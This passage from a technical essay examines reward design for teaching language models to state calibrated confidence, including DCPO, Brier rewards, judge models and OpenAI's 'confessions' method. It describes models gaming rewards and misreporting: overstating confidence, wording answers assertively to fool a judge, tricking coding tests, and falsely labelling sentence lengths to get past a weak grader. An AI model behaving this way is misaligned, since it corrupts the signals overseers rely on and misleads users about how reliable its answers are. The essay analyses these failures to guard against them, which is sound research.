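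DCPO's own confidence reward worked well in these tests, but it is not a proper scoring rule, because it can favor overstated confidence. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which blends the answer's correctness with the average accuracy of the eight responses in its group. Suppose the two are weighted equally and the group is right 70% of the time. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. If the policy cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, stating an honest 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.21, while stating 0.85 gives 0.15.

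Separation does not help if the policy rarely states low confidence. If the policy has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, and it states 0.9 in 99 out of 100 responses and 0.1 in the other, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a gradient of only 0.006 towards the calibrated 0.1 under a Brier reward. If the responses were split evenly between the two numbers, the gradient would be 0.16, about 25 times as strong.

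This may be why the results above vary so much. Damani and colleagues got their best AUROC from a base model. They also took a policy that had already been trained on correctness and trained only its analysis and confidence tokens with the Brier term. ECE dropped to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The policy was already stating high confidence on almost every question, so the reward could correct its average confidence without giving it much practice at distinguishing between questions. A developer should therefore check the spread of stated confidence before training and reward confidence from the start of the run.

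### When there is no answer key

All of these methods require knowing whether an answer is right. Most tasks that use a learned reward model, such as writing a cover letter or giving advice about a difficult colleague, have no answer key to check against. Even in mathematics, automatic checkers can make mistakes. Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers because such mistakes could make training unstable.

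The natural substitute is a judge model, but that brings back a learned proxy. Under a Brier reward, the policy learns to state the chance that the judge will accept its answer. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the best confidence is

$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.40 = 0.565$$

The policy also earns more reward by becoming more persuasive. If assertive wording makes the judge accept 60% of wrong answers, the best confidence to state rises to 0.705. The expected reward is the square of the acceptance rate, so it rises from 0.32 to 0.50. Anyone who measured calibration with the same judge would find the policy perfectly calibrated.

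Giving the judge model a reference answer helps, but some judges still mark hedged correct answers wrong. It is safer to send the judge only the extracted answer, as Damani and colleagues did in their evaluations.

Another option is to mix the two kinds of task, rewarding confidence on questions that have a key and using the reward model for everything else. If both rewards apply to the same response, the developer still has to hide the confidence score from the reward model. Suppose the reward model pays a bonus that grows evenly to $B$ at full confidence, and the Brier term has weight $k$. The best confidence is then

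$$c = p + \frac{B}{2k}$$

or 1 if that is lower. The earlier example of 0.1 per point makes $B = 1$, so with $k = 1$ the policy overstates its confidence by 0.5. Cutting this to 0.05 would take a $k$ of 10, and the reward for a right answer would have to rise to 10 as well, or deliberate mistakes would start to pay.

Mixing in questions with an answer key relies on calibration transferring to questions without one. Some transfer seems realistic, since RLCR halved the calibration error on other datasets and training on mathematics helped with obscure facts. But these tests could measure transfer only because their questions had definite answers, and open-ended advice differs more from the training questions than these tests did.

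OpenAI has tried an approach that needs no answer key. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow its answer with a "confession" that lists what a good answer should have done, whether the answer did it and where the model was unsure. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer.

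The judge can be fooled here as well, but Barak and colleagues argue that fooling it is usually harder than telling the truth. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then has the higher expected reward for the answer. In the confession, however, the model can point to the trick, which is easy to verify. Honesty earns more reward there as long as the judge accepts a true admission more often than it would accept a false denial.

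In one experiment, a deliberately weak judge graded both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label its sentences "(12)" or "(18)" regardless of their real length, and the judge caught fewer and fewer violations in the answers. Over the same training run, the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

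Confessions are better suited to catching tricks of this kind than ordinary overconfidence. The model was more likely to leave a failure out of its confession when it was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. A policy that believes Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan has no known error to confess. It might admit that it gave a confidence of 9 out of habit rather than judgement, but Barak and colleagues did not test stated confidence, and a confession covers only the questions the developer thought to ask.
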